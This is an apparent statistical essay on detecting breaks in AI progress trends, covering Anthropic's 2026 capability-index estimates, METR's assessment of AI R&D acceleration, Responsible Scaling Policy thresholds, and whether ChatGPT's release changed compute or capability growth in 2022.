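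If Gemini 1.5 Pro is dated to September, it comes after o1-mini, which scored higher, and is no longer a record. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 130 in June, becomes a record instead. With the break still held at 8 April, the slope ratio rises from 1.85 to 1.99 and F from 10.0 to 11.8. A four-month error in one date therefore changes the results about as much as some choices of statistical method.

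Random errors in dates also flatten a slope, because they spread the models out along the time axis without changing their scores. The effect is negligible for a series that spans a decade, but the eleven models after the break span only about 19 months. Date errors with a standard deviation of two months would flatten a line through them by about 9%.

Analysts must also decide whether to use the release date or the date when training ended. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but released it seven months later. If every model had the same delay, the break would move by seven months and both slopes would stay the same. But if the delay falls from seven months to three for models trained over two years, their releases span only 20 months, and steady progress looks 20% faster. The choice is especially important for a break in 2022, because OpenAI released ChatGPT after it finished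 training GPT-4 but before it released GPT-4.

### Carrying the errors into the break estimate

The simplest correction is weighted least squares, which gives each model a weight of 1 / (*s*² + ω²), where *s* is the standard deviation of its measurement error and ω is the real scatter of models around the trend. With one point of real scatter, as in the Bayesian calculation, the slopes for the 17 records become 7.9 and 14.6 points a year, and their ratio stays at 1.85. If the errors are independent, the 90% interval for the change in slope runs from 2.4 to 11.0 points a year. Weighting has little effect on the ratio because the scores of all the models that determine the earlier slope are uncertain, so none is precise enough to outweigh the others.

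To isolate the uncertainty that comes from the scores, we can treat the published intervals as independent normal distributions and fix the break in the unweighted fit at 8 April. The 90% range is then 5.0 to 11.6 points a year for the earlier slope and 13.1 to 17.9 for the later one. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one could be from about 1.2 to 3.3. Gopher, GLaM and Megatron-Turing NLG contribute 80% of the variance in the earlier slope.

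To include shared errors and uncertainty about the break date, the analyst has to repeat the whole procedure:

1. Draw a new set of scores for all the models at once, so that related errors stay together.
2. Draw new dates for models whose dates are uncertain.
3. Select the record-setters again.
4. Search for the break and fit both slopes.
5. Repeat this several thousand times and report the spread of dates and slope ratios.

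Epoch AI used part of this approach in September 2026. It refitted its trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models on 500 bootstrap versions of the whole index, then added the scatter of models around each trend line to predict the next record. The first step is easier with the Bayesian index, because fitting it already produces thousands of joint draws.

The procedure counts measurement error twice, because the published scores already contain it and drawing new values around them adds it again. This makes the simulated series noisier than the real one, and selecting the highest scores a second time inflates the records further. The intervals will usually be somewhat too wide, which is safer than treating the 17 estimates as exact.

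## Breaks near the end of a series: Anthropic's models in 2026

Measurement errors matter most when a suspected break is recent, because the new slope then depends on two or three scores. Those scores are often uncertain, since a strong new model gets nearly everything right on most existing benchmarks. It is also impossible for some time after a break to tell a change in slope from a jump. These problems all arose with Anthropic's 2026 models. In April, the company estimated from one new model that its progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.3. In November, METR estimated a factor of 1.9 from many more models.

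### What the first few models can show

Suppose an analyst knows the old trend and the break date exactly, and a company sets a new record every three months. Suppose also that the scores vary around the trend line with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, similar to the scatter in the later part of the 17-model series. The next table gives the standard error of the estimated slope change, in points a year.

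| Models since the break | Time since the break | Error if a jump is ruled out | Error if a jump is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 6.4 | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 6 months | 2.9 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 9 months | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 12 months | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 24 months | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If the pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, the first model after the break would be about 4 points above the old line, but a one-off jump of 4 points would put it in the same place. An analyst who allows for a jump needs about nine months of records to recognise a doubling, and well over a year to recognise a speed-up of a third. In practice it takes longer, because the old trend and the break date are also uncertain. The method Ho and colleagues simulated was faster, but only with frequent false alarms.

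The 17-model series shows the same delay. In the next table, the bend stays at 8 April 2024 and the series ends at successively later models.

| Last model in the series | Models after the bend | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 4 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| o1, December 2024 | 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| o3, April 2025 | 7 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 11 | 1.9 | 10.0 |

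The slope ratio was above 2 from the start. But F did not reach the 5% threshold, even for a date named in advance, until o3 came out a year after the bend. F did not pass the higher threshold, for a date found by searching, until Gemini 3 Pro, the last model in the series. Much of this delay comes from the noisy scores of 2021 and 2022, which keep F low. A break could be detected sooner for a company with a steadier record.

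### Two ratios from one new model

Anthropic relied on such a steady record in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces the AECI, the company's version of the capabilities index. The AECI uses the same S-curve method as Epoch AI's index, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic kept only its own models that set a record, fitted one line before a chosen break and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

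The company tried three break dates, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The earlier slopes are almost equal, so nearly all of the difference between the two ratios comes from the later slopes.

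A simplified example shows how one model can produce both results. Suppose Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 lie exactly on a line that rises 15.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 6 points above it. If the line bends at Opus 4.6, it must rise those extra 6 points in 61 days, so its slope increases by 6 / 0.167 = 36 points a year, which gives a ratio of 3.3. If it bends at Opus 4.5, the rise is spread over 134 days and the line must also pass close to Opus 4.6. The best fit then adds only 12.6 points a year, which gives a ratio of 1.8. A bend one week before Mythos Preview would give a ratio of 21.

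The distance from the old line is a more stable measure, because it doesn't depend on where the analyst puts the break. A distance of six points corresponds to about four and a half months of progress at the old pace. It also helps to require a minimum number of models between a break and the end of the series. Joinpoint's default settings would have rejected the break at Opus 4.6, because only one model follows it.

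The period after a break at Opus 4.6 is so short that a one-point error in Mythos Preview's score changes the later slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. The score was hard to estimate precisely because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic calculated its error bars by repeating the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. The bars are large but may still be too narrow. If a score were a simple average over independent benchmarks, this method would give error bars half as wide as they should be.

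The pace also depends on whether the analyst dates the model from internal use or from release. Anthropic staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis, which repeats the fit at each past release date using only the data available then. This is a good check for a recent break because it shows whether earlier models also looked like breaks when they were new. Anthropic concluded that its trend had bent upward, but that the size of the bend depended heavily on the data and method. It did not know whether later models would stay on the steeper line.

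### The model that stayed near the old line

Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's calculation, it was about 1.0 point above the old trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Because it scored lower than Mythos Preview, it did not set a record, and Anthropic left it out of the slope ratio. The next table shows how much the ratios in the simplified example would change if it were included.

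| Break at | Without Opus 4.7 | With Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Leaving it out is reasonable if the question is how good Anthropic's best model is. But a series of record scores can't show a return to the old trend until that trend catches up with the record. At 15.6 points a year, the old line would not have reached Mythos Preview's score until late August. If every later model had fallen back to the old line, none would have entered the series before then, and the estimated speed-up would have stayed the same.

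The two models may also belong to different series. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much, which suggests that it is about five times as large. A larger type of model could cause a jump by starting at a higher level and then improving at the old pace.

### METR's estimate in November

By November there were more models to test. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they could see scores for unreleased models, and then published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Considering other evidence too, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving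 about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it did the analysis. The lowest, which would mean almost no acceleration, is well below the 95% interval for the main estimate. An interval from one analysis doesn't include uncertainty about whether that analysis was the right one.

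The break date greatly affected the result in April, but it matters much less with a year of later models. If a steeper line starting in October gives a ratio of 1.9, starting it in December would raise the ratio only to about 2.1.

The choice of companies matters more. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. At least one other choice must lower it further, since the range goes down to 1.1. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

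The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. The best score in the industry started rising about twice as fast in 2024, mainly because of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend did not speed up until late 2025, a break that is visible in Epoch AI's public index without any internal models. On this account, a baseline that includes OpenAI already contains a period of fast progress, so the later speed-up looks smaller. If the recent pace is the same in both analyses, the baseline pace would have to be about 36% higher for the ratio to fall from 1.9 to 1.4.

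A similar disagreement had arisen over Mythos Preview. Todd reported an outside estimate that put the model on trend in Epoch AI's index, whereas Anthropic's index showed about six months of progress in two months. A reader replied that both results used the same Anthropic scores. The outside estimate had converted them to Epoch AI's scale to compare them with scores for OpenAI and Google models. Mythos Preview could therefore be far above the trend for Anthropic's models and still be on the trend for the industry.

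The 1.4 figure also depends on how well the AECI places different companies' models on one scale. In April, only a few benchmarks and models linked Anthropic's internal scores to the external ones. An error in this link could make all of Anthropic's models look too strong or too weak compared with the others, which would change the combined trend but not the ratio for Anthropic's models alone.

Outsiders can check only part of METR's work. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential details that could help competitors move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible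 interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

### A jump, a steeper slope or both

A slope ratio of 1.9 doesn't by itself rule out a jump. In the simplified example, with the bend at Opus 4.5, suppose Anthropic released a record-setting model every two months from June to October, each exactly 6 points above the old line. Progress would have returned to its old pace immediately after Mythos Preview. The fitted line would still have a slope ratio of 1.6 in October, down from 1.8 in April, because a connected line can only represent a jump as a steeper slope.

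The distance of later models from the old trend is a better way to tell a jump from a change in slope. After a pure jump, that distance stays at about 6 points. If the slope had instead risen from 15 to 29 points a year in October 2025, the best model a year later would be about 14 points above the old trend. The difference between 6 and 14 points is large enough to see even in noisy scores.

METR's main evidence against a pure jump comes from unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a single step at Mythos, with no other change in pace, could fit the public models alone, but finds that it does not fit the internal models. Including the newer internal models also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

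dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version had no trend lines, one showed only public models, and another showed only the Opus models. dprkay expected a jump with Mythos followed by a moderate acceleration, and found that this combination fitted well. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the earlier one. When dprkay allowed ten weeks for the new model to affect later ones, the ratio was 1.69. If the old pace was about 15 points a year, 1.63 gives 25 points a year, compared with 29 on METR's line.

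A fit to the Opus line without the Mythos models gave a recent slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two slopes can't both last for long, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that Opus models may be catching up by learning from Mythos, in which case part of their recent speed would be temporary.

METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. dprkay first took this as METR's reason for not fitting a jump, but later thought it might apply only to the change in slope. A single unusually large training run could have produced a jump even if compute did not grow faster afterwards.

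The internal models probably add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. Two of them each have the same date as a public model and a score within 1.7 points of it. dprkay infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, their errors are probably similar.

Unreleased models can also lead to inconsistent dating. If an analyst dated older models by release and the newest by first internal use, a six-week gap between the two dates, like the one for Mythos Preview, would make a year's progress look 13% faster.

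### Why a doubling matters

The exact ratio matters because Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets a threshold at about twice the earlier pace of progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the July 2026 version has two conditions: the company must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic had attributed the bend in April to human research, whereas METR guessed in November that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%.

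Reports of how close Anthropic was to doubling its research speed with AI differed in emphasis. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought it already had.

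The AECI can't settle this, because the interval from 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and above 2. If the interval's width stayed in proportion to the estimate, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2. The baseline is also open to dispute, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the same recent scores would give a ratio of 1.7 instead of 1.9.

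## Testing for a break in 2022

Neither training compute nor the capabilities index gives clear evidence that progress became permanently faster in 2022. Training compute grew at about the same rate before and after ChatGPT. The capabilities index has so few models around 2022 that the estimated change can be a speed-up or a slowdown, depending on the month and type of break. A real doubling of the pace could easily have gone undetected in these data.

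### Listing every choice in advance

An analyst who tests only one combination of models, start date and break date can't tell how much the result depends on those choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) suggests listing the reasonable options for each choice, running the analysis on every combination, and reporting all the results.

Steegen and colleagues tried this on a published claim that fertility during the menstrual cycle affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The original p-value was 0.012. But the original researchers could have defined fertile days, relationship status and exclusions differently, and had often done so in other papers. These options produced 180 combinations, or 120 after Steegen and colleagues removed the inconsistent ones. Only 7 of the 120 gave a p-value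 below 0.05.

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) added a chart that sorts all the estimates by size and shows which choices produced each one, and a test of whether the results as a whole could be due to chance. Their main example was the claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, for which they found 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimate had the predicted sign in 1,704 of them, but was statistically significant in only 37.

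To interpret these numbers, they shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and repeated all 1,728 analyses each time. Shuffling removes any real link between names and deaths, yet 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets had at least 37 significant results. Nearly all the original analyses agreed on the sign of the effect, but even that agreement had a p-value of 0.16, because analyses of the same data tend to agree whether or not the effect is real. In *Multicurious*, a guide to these methods, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) therefore warn against treating the share of analyses that find an effect as the probability that it exists.

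They also distinguish defensible options from equivalent ones. Two options can both be reasonable but answer different questions, in which case they belong in separate lists. For example, all notable language models show how the typical model changed, while the ten largest show how the frontier changed. Compute and capabilities also need separate lists. For the 2022 claim, the lists could look like this:

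| Decision | Frontier training compute | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5, 10 or 20 largest language models at release | record-setters or named flagships |
| Start of series | 2017, 2018 or 2020 | December 2021, March 2022 or March 2023 |
| Break date | 30 November 2022, or 6, 12 or 18 months later | same |
| Type of break | slope change or jump | same |
| Weights | equal | equal, or by measurement error |

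This gives 72 combinations for compute and 96 for capabilities. A series that starts in March 2023 can't contain a break in November 2022, so only 88 remain for capabilities. A few more would drop out because they have too few models before the break.

A joint test should use simulated series with steady growth, because shuffling the release dates would destroy the upward trend along with any break. The analyst would run every combination on each simulated series and count how many of the series produced at least as many significant speed-ups as the real data.

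Committing to a single analysis in advance would stop an analyst from choosing a favourite afterwards, but Steegen and colleagues point out that it would still be arbitrary. Short and colleagues recommend registering the whole list of analyses. It is too late to do this for 2022 without already knowing the data, because the scores and compute estimates have been public for years. Running the full list is still useful because it shows which choices the result depends on.

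### An apparent compute break in the month of ChatGPT's release

In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI fitted both types of break to the training compute of language models released between June 2017 and May 2024. The last column of the table gives each fit's BIC minus that of a single line, so a negative number favours the break.

| Models | Type of break | Break date | Growth per year afterwards (90% interval) | BIC difference |
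|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable language models | slope change | September 2019 | 6.5× (1.5 to 11,223) | +10 |
| All notable language models | jump | November 2022 | 71× (3.9 to 9,773) | +12 |
| Ten largest at release | slope change | June 2020 | 5.0× (3.1 to 7.3) | −15 |
| Ten largest at release | jump | June 2020 | 6.7× (3.5 to 9.3) | −16 |

The second row looks like strong support for the 2022 claim. A search over several years of possible dates put the break in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Growth after that was 71-fold a year, compared with 9.5-fold for a single trend line fitted to the whole period.

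But the single line describes the data better. The BIC difference of 12 corresponds to odds of about 420 to 1 in its favour, using the same approximation as for Epoch AI's Bayes factor. The single line also predicted held-out models better, with an average squared error of 2.96, compared with 3.22 for the line with a break. The data barely constrain the break date, which has an interval from January 2018 to November 2023.

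The growth rate of 71-fold a year is also implausible. It would have multiplied the compute of a typical notable language model by about 600 over the 18 months to May 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run grew only from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 5 × 10²⁵ for Google DeepMind's Gemini Ultra that December. The fit can produce such a high rate because it allows a jump, so the second line can start well below the end of the first, and because 18 months of widely scattered models are consistent with almost any slope.

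The fit with a jump was still preferred in 35% of Epoch AI's resamples. But resampling is biased towards extra breaks, and the bias is visible here. The BIC difference was between −10.4 and +10.3 in 90% of resamples, so the real data favoured the single line more strongly than nearly all the resamples did.

### How catching up produces a slowdown

Among the ten largest language models at release, the evidence for a break is much stronger, but the break is a slowdown in June 2020. The interval for the slope change runs from April 2019 to December 2021, and the interval for the jump ends in February 2022, so both end before ChatGPT's release.

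The likely reason is that language models were still catching up with the overall frontier until then. Suppose, for example, that compute at the overall frontier grows fivefold a year, and that in mid-2017 the largest language models use 1/64 of the frontier's compute. If their compute grows 20-fold a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of four each year and closes in mid-2020. From then on, language models are the frontier, and their compute can grow only as fast as chips and budgets allow, which is fivefold a year. A single trend line fitted from 2017 to 2024 would show growth of about 9-fold a year, which doesn't match the growth rate before or after mid-2020.

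The same slowdown may exist among all notable language models, since their best-fitting slope change also lowers growth, from September 2019. But this group includes many small models, and its average squared prediction error is about six times that for the ten largest models. So much scatter can easily hide a slowdown that is clear at the frontier, and the search then finds a chance pattern in late 2022 instead.

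Catching up also affects the choice of baseline. Comparing growth after ChatGPT with the average since 2017 would make frontier language models seem to have slowed in 2022, even though they slowed two years earlier. A fair comparison has to start around mid-2020, which leaves only about two and a half years of models before ChatGPT.

### Growth before and after 2022

For notable models of all kinds, the estimated growth rates of compute before and after 2022 are almost identical, but the later estimate is too uncertain to rule out a large change in either direction. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.3. In its 2024 analysis, it found the same rate since February 2022, but with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8. Compute would double every 20 months at the lower end of that interval and every 3.5 months at the upper end. Compared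 with the 4.1-fold rate for 2010 to 2024, the slope on a log scale could have fallen by as much as 70% or risen by as much as 75%.

The growth estimate is more precise for frontier language models. Epoch AI's trends page, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in their training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The estimate is now based on models that were among the five largest at release. The 2024 analysis also found fivefold annual growth after June 2020, so the estimate has not changed after more than two years of new models.

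However, a constant average doesn't prove that growth was constant. If compute had grown fourfold a year for the three years before 2023 and 6.25-fold a year for the three years after, the average would still be fivefold, even though the slope on a log scale would have risen by about a third. To rule this out, someone would have to fit a break in late 2022 to the newer data, starting in mid-2020. Recent growth may also have been uneven. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI considers this part of a broader trend in which the compute of leading models has grown more slowly than people expected a year earlier.

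Another check is to extend a line from before 2022 and see whether later models lie on it. Epoch AI started from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP and released in May 2020.

| Growth per year from GPT-3 | Prediction for March 2023 (GPT-4) | Prediction for December 2023 (Gemini Ultra) |
|---|---|---|
| 4× | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Estimated compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

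Both models are close to the extended lines, as expected if nothing changed in 2022. But the analysts chose these two growth rates using data that included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. With only the data from before GPT-3, they would have found 3.2-fold growth for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the frontier. At those rates, the prediction for GPT-4 ranges from about 0.8 × 10²⁵ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 is well within this range, but so are many models that would have been off the trend.

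Google had an obvious reason to respond to ChatGPT, so a break might be easier to see in its models. Epoch AI tested whether Gemini Ultra showed Google DeepMind scaling up faster than before. As with a slope change, allowing a jump in the trend improved BIC but not the predictions for held-out models. Growth after the jump was faster or slower than before, depending on the details of the fit. Epoch AI concluded that the recent surge was in line with Google DeepMind's earlier growth.

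### A capability break that changes sign

In the 17-model capabilities series, a slope change placed at 15 March 2022, when GPT-3.5 set a record, looks like a slowdown from 22.8 to 10.3 points a year. A slope change placed at 30 November, the day ChatGPT was released, looks like a speed-up from 6.8 to 12.1 points a year. Neither change is close to statistically significant, with F values of 0.6 and 1.0.

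No record-setting model came out between these dates, so the same 17 scores produce both results. Epoch AI's file includes models from those months, such as Google's PaLM with 114.6 points, but none beat GPT-3.5's 118.6. As the break date moves later through the gap, the estimated change shrinks to zero around 7 May 2022 and then reverses. With a break in March, the earlier slope depends on how quickly scores rose among four models released within 14 weeks, whereas with a break in November it depends mainly on how far those four models, as a group, are from the later line.

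Other reasonable ways to fit a break in November also change the sign:

| Fit | Pace before | Pace after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope change, 15 March 2022 | 22.8 | 10.3 | 0.46 |
| Slope change, 30 November 2022 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 0.33 |
| Separate lines before and after 30 November 2022 | 45.3 | 12.7 | 0.049 |
| Slope changes on 30 November 2022 and 8 April 2024 | 19.5 | 0.9 | 0.008 |

The separate lines are barely significant at the 5% level, and they make no sense as a description of progress. The line through the first four models is so steep that by the end of November 2022 it reaches 150 points, which GPT-5 scored in August 2025. The second line then starts 35 points lower.

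The last row, which is more informative, tests whether adding a slope change in November 2022 improves a fit that already has one in April 2024. It does, but the added break is a slowdown from 19.5 points a year to 0.9, and the pace then rises to 16.3 in April 2024. The p-value of 0.008 is too low because the test treats the April date as known, although a search selected it. The middle segment also covers only two models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

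This fit explains why the simple slope change in November 2022 looks like a speed-up. The single line after November has a pace of 12.1, which averages the slow year after GPT-4 and the fast progress of 2024 and 2025. From March 2023 to February 2024, the record rose by only 0.8 points. Most of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from models released well over a year after ChatGPT. If the trend in record scores changed at all around the end of 2022, it seems to have paused.

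### How large a break the series could have revealed

The p-value of 0.33 for the slope change in November 2022 would be good evidence against a break only if the test had a good chance of finding one. The standard error of the estimated change is

*s* / √*D* = 3.97 / √0.556 = 5.3 points a year.

Here *s* is the typical distance of the models from the fitted line, and *D* is the same measure of information as in the Bayesian calculation. For a break in April 2024, *D* is 1.94, so the series contains about three and a half times as much information about a break then as about one in November 2022.

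With 14 degrees of freedom, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 2.14 standard errors from zero. To reach this level four times in five, the true change has to be about 0.87 standard errors larger still:

5.3 × (2.14 + 0.87) = 16 points a year.

The pace would have had to more than triple, from 6.8 to 22.8 points a year, for the test to detect a change. Smaller changes would usually have gone undetected.

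| True pace after November 2022 | Speed-up | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 1.5× | 9% |
| 13.6 | 2× | 22% |
| 20.4 | 3× | 66% |
| 22.8 | 3.4× | 80% |

A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence against a doubling of the pace. It would occur in 95% of series without a break and in 78% of series with a doubling, so it is only 1.2 times as likely if nothing changed as if the pace doubled. Someone who at first thought the two equally likely should lower the probability of a doubling from 50% to about 45%.

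The confidence interval shows the uncertainty more directly than the p-value. The 90% interval for the change runs from −4 to +15 points a year, which includes a substantial slowdown, no change, and a tripling of the pace. Steegen and colleagues similarly say that non-significant results represent nothing more than uncertainty.

Low power also makes significant results misleading. In this series, an estimated speed-up has to be at least 11.4 points a year to be significant. If the pace had really doubled, an increase of 6.8 points a year, any significant estimate of that speed-up would be at least two-thirds too high.

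Better early scores would help most. If all the models were only 1.6 points from the line, like those released since April 2024, a change of 6.5 points a year, close to a doubling of the pace, would be enough to detect a break. More models after the break would help less. Even if the later line were known exactly, the pace would still have to rise by about 6 points a year at the present level of noise. Researchers can't add leading models to 2022, but they could run more benchmarks on the old models that are still available.

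The true power is probably lower than calculated here, because the earlier slope depends entirely on the noisiest scores.

### The delay between investment and release

The power calculation puts the break on the day of ChatGPT's release, although any effect on new models would have come later. A company that decided in December 2022 to spend more had to obtain chips, then train and test a model. If it could rent chips that were already running, it might have released a larger model within a year.

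New buildings take longer. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article about the apparent slowdown in scaling, points out that even the richest AI companies need time to build large enough data centers. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and that training runs are not worth extending beyond about nine months. OpenAI took seven months to release GPT-4 after training it. These times add up to 40 months, which would delay the first models from such a data center until spring 2026. This is an upper limit on the delay before the first effects of the race, because the data centers of 2023 were much smaller.

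Companies also responded at different speeds, so the effect would have built up gradually. The trend would then curve over a year or two, which is harder to detect than a sudden change of the same size.

The next table repeats the test on the capabilities series with different delays and two start dates. Each cell gives the pace before and after the break in points a year, followed by F.

| Delay after ChatGPT | Series from December 2021 | Series from March 2022 |
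|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 → 12.1, F = 1.0 | only one model before the break |
| 6 months | 7.1 → 13.2, F = 2.7 | −0.8 → 13.9, F = 14 |
| 12 months | 7.5 → 14.7, F = 7.2 | 2.2 → 15.5, F = 45 |
| 18 months | 8.6 → 15.8, F = 9.4 | 5.1 → 16.5, F = 43 |

All seven fits show a speed-up, and five of them would be significant if the analyst had named the date in advance. But the seven fits share 14 models, including those from the slow year after GPT-4, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Significance also depends on the delay. In the full series, the speed-up is significant with a delay of a year but not with a delay of six months, and nobody stated in 2022 which delay to expect.

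If someone had predicted at the time that the trend would change within 18 months of ChatGPT's release, the search for a break could be limited to that period, which includes the best-fitting date, 8 April 2024. Davies's formula, which corrects for searching over many dates, then gives a p-value of about 0.015, or about 0.05 after a rough adjustment for dependent errors. This is the strongest case for an effect of ChatGPT that can be made from the capabilities index, and it depends on a prediction that nobody is known to have made.

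Allowing for a delay also makes it harder to refute the claim that ChatGPT changed the trend. With a delay of up to 18 months, the claim predicts the same slope change as explanations based on new training methods or on measurement errors in the early scores. Training compute could help distinguish these explanations, because a race for investment should have made compute grow faster before or along with capabilities. The steady fivefold growth in compute since 2020 is evidence against a large effect of this kind, but extra money could also have paid for researchers, better data and more experiments, which would not appear in the compute of the final training run.
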